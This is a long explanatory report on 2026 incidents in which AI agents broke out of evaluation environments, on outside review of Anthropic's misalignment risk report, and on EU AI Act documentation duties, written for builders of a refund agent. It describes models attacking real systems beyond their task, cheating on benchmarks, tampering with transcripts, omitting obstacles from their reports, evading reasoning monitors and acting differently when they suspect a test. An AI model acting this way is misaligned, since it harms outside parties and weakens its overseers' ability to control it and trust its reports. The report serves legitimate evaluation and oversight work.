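An unwanted connection can also raise a score. ComplexDiscovery reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fetched benchmark answers from GitHub because the list of sites it could visit was too permissive. In OpenAI's test, the grading program checked only whether the answer was right, and many agents had already got the right answer by cheating. A pass in one of those runs doesn't show that the model could do the task.

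Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. If all 198 were impossible, an honest model could score at most 78%, and a higher score would suggest cheating. Builders can therefore ask whether anyone has confirmed that every task in an agent benchmark can be solved within the rules.

The runs that went wrong were rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's six come to about one in 23,500. Removing them would hardly change an average score. But a single such run makes it false to claim that the model never attacked an outside system during testing, and a provider can make that claim in good faith months before anyone finds the run.

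Test results are also less independent when providers share a supplier. If three providers each publish a score from the same supplier's environment, a buyer can't tell from agreement between the scores whether the environment works. The fault can distort comparisons between models, because a persistent model makes more use of an open connection. In UK AISI's test, 21% of Mythos 5's runs went out of bounds, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

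A refund agent depends on prompt-injection scores rather than hacking scores, and most of the injection scores that a builder can compare across providers come from Gray Swan. A defect in Gray Swan's benchmark would affect the scores of all those providers at once. Mistakes in test settings can also go unnoticed for a long time, as happened with the mislabeled thinking settings that Gray Swan caught in Anthropic's older system cards.

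Irregular's post, OpenAI's August 4 statement and Anthropic's July 30 report describe the intrusions but do not list the published scores that came from the affected environments. A builder that has relied on a hacking score from one of these providers has to ask the provider whether the score came from one of those environments.

### What the models did that planned tests had missed

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the way the tests had been run. The prompts had told Claude that there was no internet access, and Anthropic argued that Claude therefore mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, because it now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote in its reasoning.

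To check, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript of the package incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the same tool results without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

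Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often.

Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way permits the next step, and recklessness, or pursuing a task even when that could do harm. Its system cards had described milder forms of both, but its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this severe, partly because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

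Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 (the model behind Fable 5.1) did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

UK AISI and Anthropic published further analyses of the GitHub attack on October 23. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 still went ahead when UK AISI told it that its target was a real person with no part in the test. A builder therefore can't count on a reminder in the prompt that the consequences are real to prevent an attack.

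Hacking tests are very different from handling kettle refunds. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything, and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, but a shop using the API gets neither.

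Milder incidents have also occurred in ordinary tasks. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* covers cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 after extending its review to other tests and to its staff's use of Claude. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a web form without submitting it, but submitted it because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. It also sent a police tip line an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder, which the system filtered out as spam. Anthropic suspended internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safety measures worked.

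The form case is similar to a refund agent's work. If the agent is only instructed to prepare a refund and wait for approval, whether it waits depends on the model. If its account can prepare refunds but can't send them, no refund goes out when the agent is wrong about what the next screen will be.

Anthropic now advises testers to state limits in prompts as instructions, not as facts about the environment, and this advice is useful to builders too. If a bug in a shop's software allows refunds to other cards, the model may find that the statement "Refunds go only to the original card" is false, but the instruction "Do not refund to any other card" still applies.

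Checking an agent by reading its reasoning can also fail. Anthropic ran new monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behavior in a model's reasoning on the incident transcripts. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. If the shop uses a second AI model to review refunds, that model should see the order record and the payment request as well as the refund agent's explanation.

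### Records, notice and tracing

To prevent further incidents, the tester Irregular plans to document each challenge's setup with its customers and recheck its environments before every run, since someone can at any time register a domain name that matches one in a challenge. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is in scope and monitor the run live.

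Prevention can fail, and the buyer then needs to find out which results the fault affected. A commentary in SC Media proposes three contract terms for that purpose:

1. The tester keeps a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment, the network policy in force, the permitted targets, the model and safeguard settings, and a reference to the stored evidence. It also notes whether the run shared infrastructure with other customers.
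2. The tester notifies every customer whose runs passed through a defective shared component, even if the defect came to light in someone else's test. Most incident clauses cover only harm to the customer's own data or accounts.
3. The customer can ask the tester to trace its past runs and report which of them used the faulty configuration.

A written promise that the environment is isolated can't replace the record, because the customer needs the record most when the promise is false.

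The incidents suggest that the contract should also set how long the tester keeps records. A tester that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost those of the January run in April, four months before Anthropic found the run. The tester also has to store the logs where the model can't change them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

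Testers who answer a question about tracing should state what they searched and how, since Anthropic's first search of its own records was incomplete. METR (2026) worded its result with suitable care, reporting that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

| Evidence | Company that pays for testing | Ordinary customer of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Dated run records | Can require them in the contract | Can ask who ran a published test, when, and with what network access and safeguards |
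| Notice of defects in shared infrastructure | Can require it, whoever found the defect | Can ask the provider to announce corrections to published results |
| Tracing of past runs | Can require it, with a deadline | Can ask whether a particular published figure came from the faulty environment |

A provider can decline the requests in the table's last column. A small shop has no contract with Irregular or Gray Swan, and its standard terms with the provider are unlikely to cover test infrastructure. It is also unlikely to get raw transcripts. Members of Congress complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office, that the company had been unwilling to give them information they had requested about the incidents. Anthropic did give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, so outside reviewers can see far more than customers can.

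The questions in that column are still reasonable, since they concern only a few facts about a result the provider chose to publish. A provider that runs its tests properly should have the answers on file. If it can't say whether the test environment had internet access, the shop should give that result little weight.

An ordinary customer can also ask about a vendor's past incidents, one of five questions in SUCCESS's *How to Vet an AI Vendor After 3 Frontier AI Failures* (2026). The article wrongly states that outside testers ran all the tests involved, but the question is worth asking, and much of the answer is already public. Disclosing incidents shouldn't by itself count against a provider. Anthropic found its cases because it searched for them, and a company that has never searched will report a clean record whether or not it had incidents.

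When the shop pays a firm to attack its refund agent, it is the buyer of the testing and can ask for all three terms. SC Media's commentary notes that red teaming of agents has become much cheaper, so more small companies will be able to do this. They can also make Irregular's mistake. If the test copy of the refund agent holds live payment credentials, a successful attack sends real money. An invented customer's email address may also belong to a real person. The shop should give the test copy a separate payment account with no money in it and use addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for such purposes.

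The shop should also record which test results justified each permission it gives the agent. If the provider or a testing firm later withdraws a result, the shop can see at once that, say, the $400 refund limit depended on it, and cut the limit to $20 until someone repeats the test.

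## An outside review of a provider's safety claim: METR and Anthropic

Run records and defect notices let a buyer check individual test results. Providers also make claims too broad for any single test to verify, such as that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic made that claim in August 2026 and gave its internal argument to METR, the nonprofit evaluation group that was also looking into the summer's incidents. METR thought the argument inadequate but agreed with the conclusion for its own reasons.

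### Anthropic's case for "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a 186-page assessment of catastrophic risks. One section covers misalignment, the tendency of a model to act in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic's concern is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions and so make a later disaster more likely. The report describes eight ways this could happen. A model might hold back effort on safety research, or actively sabotage it. It might plant backdoors in code or corrupt training data to help later models, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic. It might also tamper with other AI developers' research or major governments' decisions.

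The assessment covers models up to July 15, 2026, and centers on Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic considers Model 2 slightly more capable overall and does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Axios reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

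The incidents particularly weakened Anthropic's inference that widespread accidental misalignment was unlikely and would be obvious if it happened. Anthropic had based this on models it deliberately trained to misbehave in most situations, whose misbehavior was easy to spot. It became less confident of the inference after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic published the report before reviewing the transcripts of the UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project, so the "low" rating did not account for some of the worst evidence about a model it covered.

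Anthropic sorts possible misalignment into three kinds. For each kind, it in effect multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would probably do, and the chance that safeguards fail to prevent that harm, so one small factor is enough to keep the product small.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from past behavior | High; Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
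| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, only in some situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that its models probably can't deliberately get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that is right, the absence of evidence of sabotage is a good sign. Suppose a reader initially sees a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. A clean record lowers that chance to about 1% if Anthropic's checks would expose such a fault 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if they would expose it 30% of the time.

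Anthropic also expects that a model that wanted to do harm would try more than once, that some attempts would reach systems Anthropic monitors, and that its staff would notice at least one and step in. A monitor that catches three attempts in ten would catch at least one of ten independent attempts 97% of the time, but attempts that exploit the same gap in the monitoring are not independent. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, which also found several new vulnerabilities.

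### What METR saw and why it agreed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single document, the internal version of Anthropic's report, and call the review "relatively lightweight". They agreed to do it before Anthropic announced closer access for independent evaluators, so they did not get that access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

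METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Similarly, if a shop's agent has never paid a fraudster, that record alone doesn't show whether the model resists fraud well or the refund tool was broken all month.

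The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version still contains some unflattering disclosures. The topics that thezvi highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report* include an instance of unrestricted agents working unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and training that put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. Grading pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes that reasoning less useful to a monitor.

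METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, based partly on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of such automation. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

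METR's access has also varied. For a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR received an unredacted copy and other materials. In October it had only the report and did not test Anthropic's claims against transcripts or the models, so its agreement then is best read as an informed second opinion on Anthropic's argument.

### What the review means for a refund agent

The first row of Anthropic's argument matters most to a builder. Anthropic accepts that its models have known kinds of misalignment, which it thinks amount to trying too hard to do the given task. It still rates the risk as low because "harm" here means catastrophe. A refund agent that bypasses an approval step to close a customer's case shows this kind of misalignment. The shop bears the cost, but the incident adds almost nothing to the risk that Anthropic and METR were rating.

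METR's reason for agreeing doesn't help the shop either. A model may be too limited to sabotage a research lab unnoticed, but the shop's agent already has the skills to issue a wrong refund. A judgment based on limited capability also stops holding as models improve. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 almost four months after the report's cut-off date, so a shop that uses it can't cite METR's October verdict as a review of its model.

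The monitoring described in Anthropic's report mostly covers the company's own use of its models. Anthropic argues that outside customers use them less and for more conservative purposes. It rates a catastrophe that began with a customer as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If Anthropic's monitors might miss a catastrophe that began with a customer, the shop can't expect them to notice a $400 refund to the wrong card, so it has to keep and read its own logs.

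Anthropic let critics read an internal document and publish a harsh verdict, even though it could veto what they wrote. That makes its other disclosures somewhat easier for a builder to believe. But a builder who writes "METR found Claude safe" in a purchasing file would misstate what METR reviewed and what it concluded.

Other published tests come closer to everyday errors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several that OpenAI runs on its GPT-6.2 models. They check whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial, conceals an obstacle from its user, takes destructive actions or exceeds its permissions in realistic work settings, or carries out unauthorized requests from other agents. A refund agent could do any of these things. According to OpenAI's card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting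 their work. This gives a shop that uses either model more reason to check the agent's reports against the payment log.

### Checking models before anyone releases them

Most outside testing happens shortly before a launch, so it can miss a model like Model 2 that never launches. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release and that testing before release does not adequately manage the risk. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

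On October 14, 2026, METR published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Under the proposal, outside reviewers would assess unreleased models by first surveying the misbehavior the company has on record, then testing whether that record understates the risk.

The second step matters because a record contains only what someone noticed. The January break-in was in Anthropic's transcripts for months before anyone found it. Reviewers can estimate how much a record misses by planting known cases. Suppose they hide 50 staged incidents among a company's transcripts and the company's monitors find 40. If the monitors have also found eight real incidents, the true number is probably about ten (8 ÷ 0.8). If they find only ten of the 50 staged incidents, the true number is probably about 40 (8 ÷ 0.2). The estimate assumes that real incidents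 are as easy to spot as staged ones, which would be wrong if a model hides what it did.

Reviewers can't do either step from a written report alone. For the survey, they need transcripts from tests, training and staff use, and employees who can explain them. To test the record, they need to run the unreleased model themselves and try to get misbehavior past the monitors. METR's access at OpenAI was closer to this than its access for the October review was.

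A shop can do both steps with its own agent for very little money. It can collect every refund that staff later reversed, then add 20 fake bad refunds to the month's log and count how many its reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches five, the list of reversed refunds probably contains about a quarter of all the bad refunds.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these assessments rely on how models behave under observation, and newer models are getting better at recognising tests. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without writing it down. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Counting how often a model writes "this looks like a test" may therefore understate its awareness. According to a measure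 cheema pointed to, the suspicion of being tested shaped Fable 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts.

That 43% allows a rough estimate of how far off a result could be. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and normally the rest of the time. The audit would then record only 57% of the misbehavior that would occur if the model never suspected a test, so the true rate would be about 1.75 times the measured one (1 ÷ 0.57). An error of that size would rarely change a shop's decision. The error could be much larger if the model is most suspicious in the scenarios most likely to prompt misbehavior, which is plausible because those scenarios often look the most contrived.

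The bias can also make a model look less safe in tests than it is in real use. OpenAI studied models that often "metagame", or reason about how a test works and what it rewards. It was surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what the test measures help explain the gap. For instance, a model that thinks an exercise tests persistence might continue despite a warning that it would obey in real use.

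In the same study, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A builder can therefore use such a test to choose between two models, but shouldn't treat the score as the rate to expect in its own product. An unchanged test can also lose value over time. OpenAI notes that a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Some researchers think the problem is becoming severe. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dan Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that researchers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where the models think nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more hopeful about current models. He told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that they don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task, but that it is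 very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested.

#### Partial remedies

Watching models in real use avoids some of the problem, since real work gives a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. OpenAI monitors its models in production and tracks signs of misalignment during training. It also uses AI agents to try to provoke misbehavior, which covers rare situations that might not come up in ordinary use for months. Monitoring can still miss misbehavior that is hidden from it. In an October 6 post, METR warned that AI systems may start covering up evidence of misbehavior and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

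Reviewing old transcripts can find problems that live monitoring missed, but the search criteria limit which ones. When Anthropic widened its search after the summer's incidents, it had Claude read only the transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. That was a sensible way to look for break-ins, but it would have missed an agent that lied to its user without going online.

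Researchers can also search inside the model for a pattern associated with suspecting a test, suppress it much as abliteration suppresses refusals, and run the test again. A rise in misbehavior suggests the original score was too good. But suppressing the pattern may also disturb other abilities, and the edited model isn't the one people will use. Only someone with access to the weights can do this, so a customer of a closed model has to ask the provider whether it ran such a test and how much the score changed.

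A builder can make its own tests harder for the model to recognise. An inbox in which every customer has the same surname and every order cost exactly $100 is easy to spot as a test. To show the model nearly what it sees on a working day, the shop could instead replay last month's real emails and order records, with names altered, through a copy of the agent whose refund tool only records requests. It could add hidden instructions to a few of the emails.

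### What happens to outsiders' findings

Even a good outside test does little for customers if the provider ignores the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), written by Stephen Casper and three co-authors and published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how companies publicly responded to such tests. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of those (86%).

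A company counted as responding only if it published a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and credited the finding for it. A company that quietly fixed the problem counted as not responding. Providers sometimes make such changes without announcing them, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 stopped downgrading the question "What is protein?" So the 86% is better read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. But a customer who can't see a fix is not much better off than one whose provider made none, because neither can tell whether the published finding still applies.

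A search for government policy responses to 211 adverse findings identified responses to 40 of them, only one of which involved binding action.

The monitoring review also found a possible way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to escape security restrictions and act with their user's full permissions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. That response was better than most, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. A builder who finds an adverse result about its model can ask the provider what changed as a result and who tested the change.

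### Who sets the terms

AI companies largely set the conditions for outside testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. It got four and cut the scope of its work. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for legal mandates.

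A system card rarely mentions the limits of an outside review, such as how long it lasted. If a provider writes that an outside group found no serious problem, the builder should look for that group's own report and check how many days the group had, because a four-day review that finds nothing is weak evidence against a weakness that takes two weeks to find.

An evaluator can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and in August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But it gets free use of the companies' products and works with their unreleased models, and it acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that publishes a blunt review could lose the chance to do another. METR's October verdict on Anthropic is some evidence that it will take that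 risk.

More access has tended to come with tighter limits on publication. The table compares three of METR's engagements in 2026.

| Engagement | What the outsiders could see | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report review, October | Anthropic's internal report | The full review; Anthropic did not use its veto |
| OpenAI monitoring test, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, for three weeks | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
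| Study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed, August–October | Internal data and staff interviews, over 11 weeks | The conclusions, without much of the key evidence |

The evaluators at OpenAI had no right to disclose what the company redacted, but at Anthropic METR could at least say that redactions had affected evidence behind its conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, also notes this. METR explains in its summary, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR would like.

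The companies have reasons for these limits. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, found that AI companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. To address the risk, evaluators in the OpenAI exercise worked under escort on company devices that never left the premises.

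These concerns justify keeping training methods and attack details secret, but they are a poor reason to withhold the facts a builder needs, such as which model version the evaluator tested, how long the testing lasted, and whether the company could block publication. Publishing those facts would not help a competitor build a better model.

### The September pledge and graded assurance

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. They also promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece critical of the commitment, notes that it is voluntary and not binding. A builder can ask a signatory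 to name its auditor and say when it will publish the results, but has no claim if the signatory refuses.

It is also unclear what standards an auditor would use. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against established rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI safety has no equivalent yet. Cotra observes that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and wants companies to publish the underlying evidence.

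Cotra's objection applies most strongly to the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's report, and less to a builder's questions. For example, an outsider with a test account and the payment log can check in an afternoon whether a refund agent ever sends a refund to a card other than the original one.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops standards for AI audits, proposes grading audits by the level of assurance they give. At the lower end, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the upper end, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Such a scale would stop a company from calling both a four-day test and a year of close inspection simply "audited". METR's October review, which covered one document and involved no testing, would belong near the bottom.

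However, an evaluator can have extensive access without being independent. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access much like an employee's. NPR reported that Accenture has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to large companies, and that the two firms' press releases did not mention the possible conflict. Judged on access alone, Accenture's evaluators would rank above METR's October reviewers. A builder who reads that an auditor had full access to a provider should also find out what else the provider pays that auditor to do.

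## What the law makes a provider hand over: the EU AI Act

Nearly all the evidence in the cases so far is public because a provider or an outside tester chose to publish it. The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to give documentation to the businesses that build on them. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The documentation must cover what the model is and how to connect it to other software, but it doesn't have to include any safety test results.

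Under the Act, anyone who puts an AI system into service under their own name is a provider. If the shop with the refund agent sells to customers in the EU, it would be a provider under the Act. The Act's term for a company that builds a system on someone else's model is "downstream provider". In this report, "provider" still means the company that trained the model, and the shop is still the builder.

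### What Annex XII covers

The European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces the law as of July 27, 2026. Under Article 53(1)(b), the documentation that a provider supplies to builders must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the 11 items in the annex reproduced on the Commission's *Annex XII* page.

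| Annex XII item | What the shop could learn from it |
|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks and suitable kinds of system | Whether the provider supports agents that act for customers |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | What the shop may not do with the model |
| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | Which release this is and how the provider offers it |
| 1(d) Interaction with outside hardware and software | How the model calls a refund tool |
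| 1(e) Versions of relevant software | Which version of the interface to build on |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | How large a server the model needs, if the shop runs it |
| 1(g) Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether the model can read a photo of a broken kettle |
| 1(h) Licence | Whether commercial use is allowed |
| 2(a) Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | How to pass in an email so that the model treats it as a document |
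| 2(b) Maximum size of inputs and outputs | How long a chain of emails the model can take |
| 2(c) Data for training, testing and validation | What kinds of data the provider used, and where they came from |

The word "testing" appears only in the annex's last item, which concerns the data, not the test scores. Two providers could therefore hand over equally complete documents even if attackers get past one model far more often than the other, as they did in Gray Swan's September benchmark. The annex helps a builder identify its model but gives it almost no information for judging whether the provider's tests were relevant or credible.

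### Where the test results go

Annex XI lists what a provider must document for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and for national authorities. Its second section covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must describe its evaluations in detail, including criteria, metrics and results, along with any red teaming. That section doesn't apply to other models, but Article 53(1)(a) still includes evaluation results in the documents that authorities can request. A provider may therefore have the evidence a builder wants, and be required to keep it up to date, but the builder has no automatic right to see it.

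The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories must update it when something undermines its conclusions, such as further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or evidence that the tests were unsound. If a deliberate change to the model makes an update necessary, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

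The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results and protections, and a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one needs no summary. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which gives separate figures for each model that answered, goes far beyond this minimum.

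Even the full Model Report might not help the shop. The Code mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, so the report could leave out how often a hidden instruction in an email leads an agent to issue a refund.

Incident reports also go to the authorities. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send the AI Office a first report. If it found out on July 20, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in, the report would be due by July 25. The Code sets no matching deadline for warning customers, so a builder would probably learn of such a breach from the news.

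### The Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form that collects most of this documentation. Boxes beside each entry show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or builders.

| Topic | Builders receive | Only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, public versions, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | Proof of authenticity, such as a secure hash |
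| Size and format | Architecture, input and output limits, a range for the number of parameters | The exact number of parameters |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable systems, required hardware and software | Nothing further |
| Training | Types and sources of data, and how the provider processed them | Training methods, how the provider obtained the data, checks for bias |
| Resources | Nothing | Computing power and energy |

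The form has no entry for safety test results, even in the columns for authorities, because the safety chapter covers them. If a provider kept to the suggested lengths, its written descriptions for builders would total only about 1,100 words.

Withholding the secure hash from builders is odd, because they need it to verify an open-weight model's files. Providers can publish it anyway, and builders who download the weights should ask for it.

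Signatories should give builders the entries meant for them without being asked, but authorities must request theirs and state the legal basis and purpose. Each signatory also publishes a contact point for questions. On Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* web page, for example, visitors choose their role before sending an inquiry.

The signatory must revise the form whenever the model changes, even if the new version keeps the same name, and must keep old copies until ten years after the model went on sale. Each form has a version number and a date, so the shop can ask for the copy that was current when it tested its agent and compare it with today's. But the chapter doesn't require providers to tell builders about revisions, so the shop has to check for them itself.

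### Asking for more than the form

A builder can also ask a signatory for information that isn't on the form. If the builder needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations that matter for its system and to comply with the Act, the signatory must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. Intellectual property and trade secrets limit the duty.

Whether a provider must give builders an attack success rate is open to argument. A provider could point out that Article 53(1) lists evaluation results in point (a), which covers information for the authorities, but not in point (b), which covers information for builders. It could add that the Code ties requests to both understanding the model and complying with the law, and that the builder of a refund agent has few legal duties. The builder could answer that Annex XII is only a minimum, and that obeying the hidden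 instructions in one email out of twenty is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word, which nobody can understand without a number.

The builder's reading seems better for summary figures, because Article 53 requires the provider to help the builder understand the model as well as supply the listed items. It is much weaker for the text of the attacks, which the builder doesn't need. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, the builder should use the law's own terms in a request and ask, for instance, which known limitations affect an agent that reads customers' emails and calls a payment tool.

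Under Articles 53(7) and 78, anyone who receives an answer must also keep its confidential information confidential, and the Code adds that they must protect it against cyberattacks. The shop couldn't post a provider's private figures online or swap them with another shop. It should get the provider's permission before showing them to a firm it has hired to attack its agent. Confidentiality makes it easier for providers to share results, but it also stops builders from pooling their answers and noticing differences between them.

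### Exemptions and late starters

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to give builders the documentation required by Article 53(1)(b) if the weights, architecture and information on use are public and the model does not pose systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A builder using a small open-weight model can therefore inspect the files but may have no legal right to documentation explaining them. For a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, the builder would have to find out whether the licence qualifies and whether the model counts as a systemic risk.

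Providers have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2, 2025, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1 but not to the newer models in this autumn's tests.

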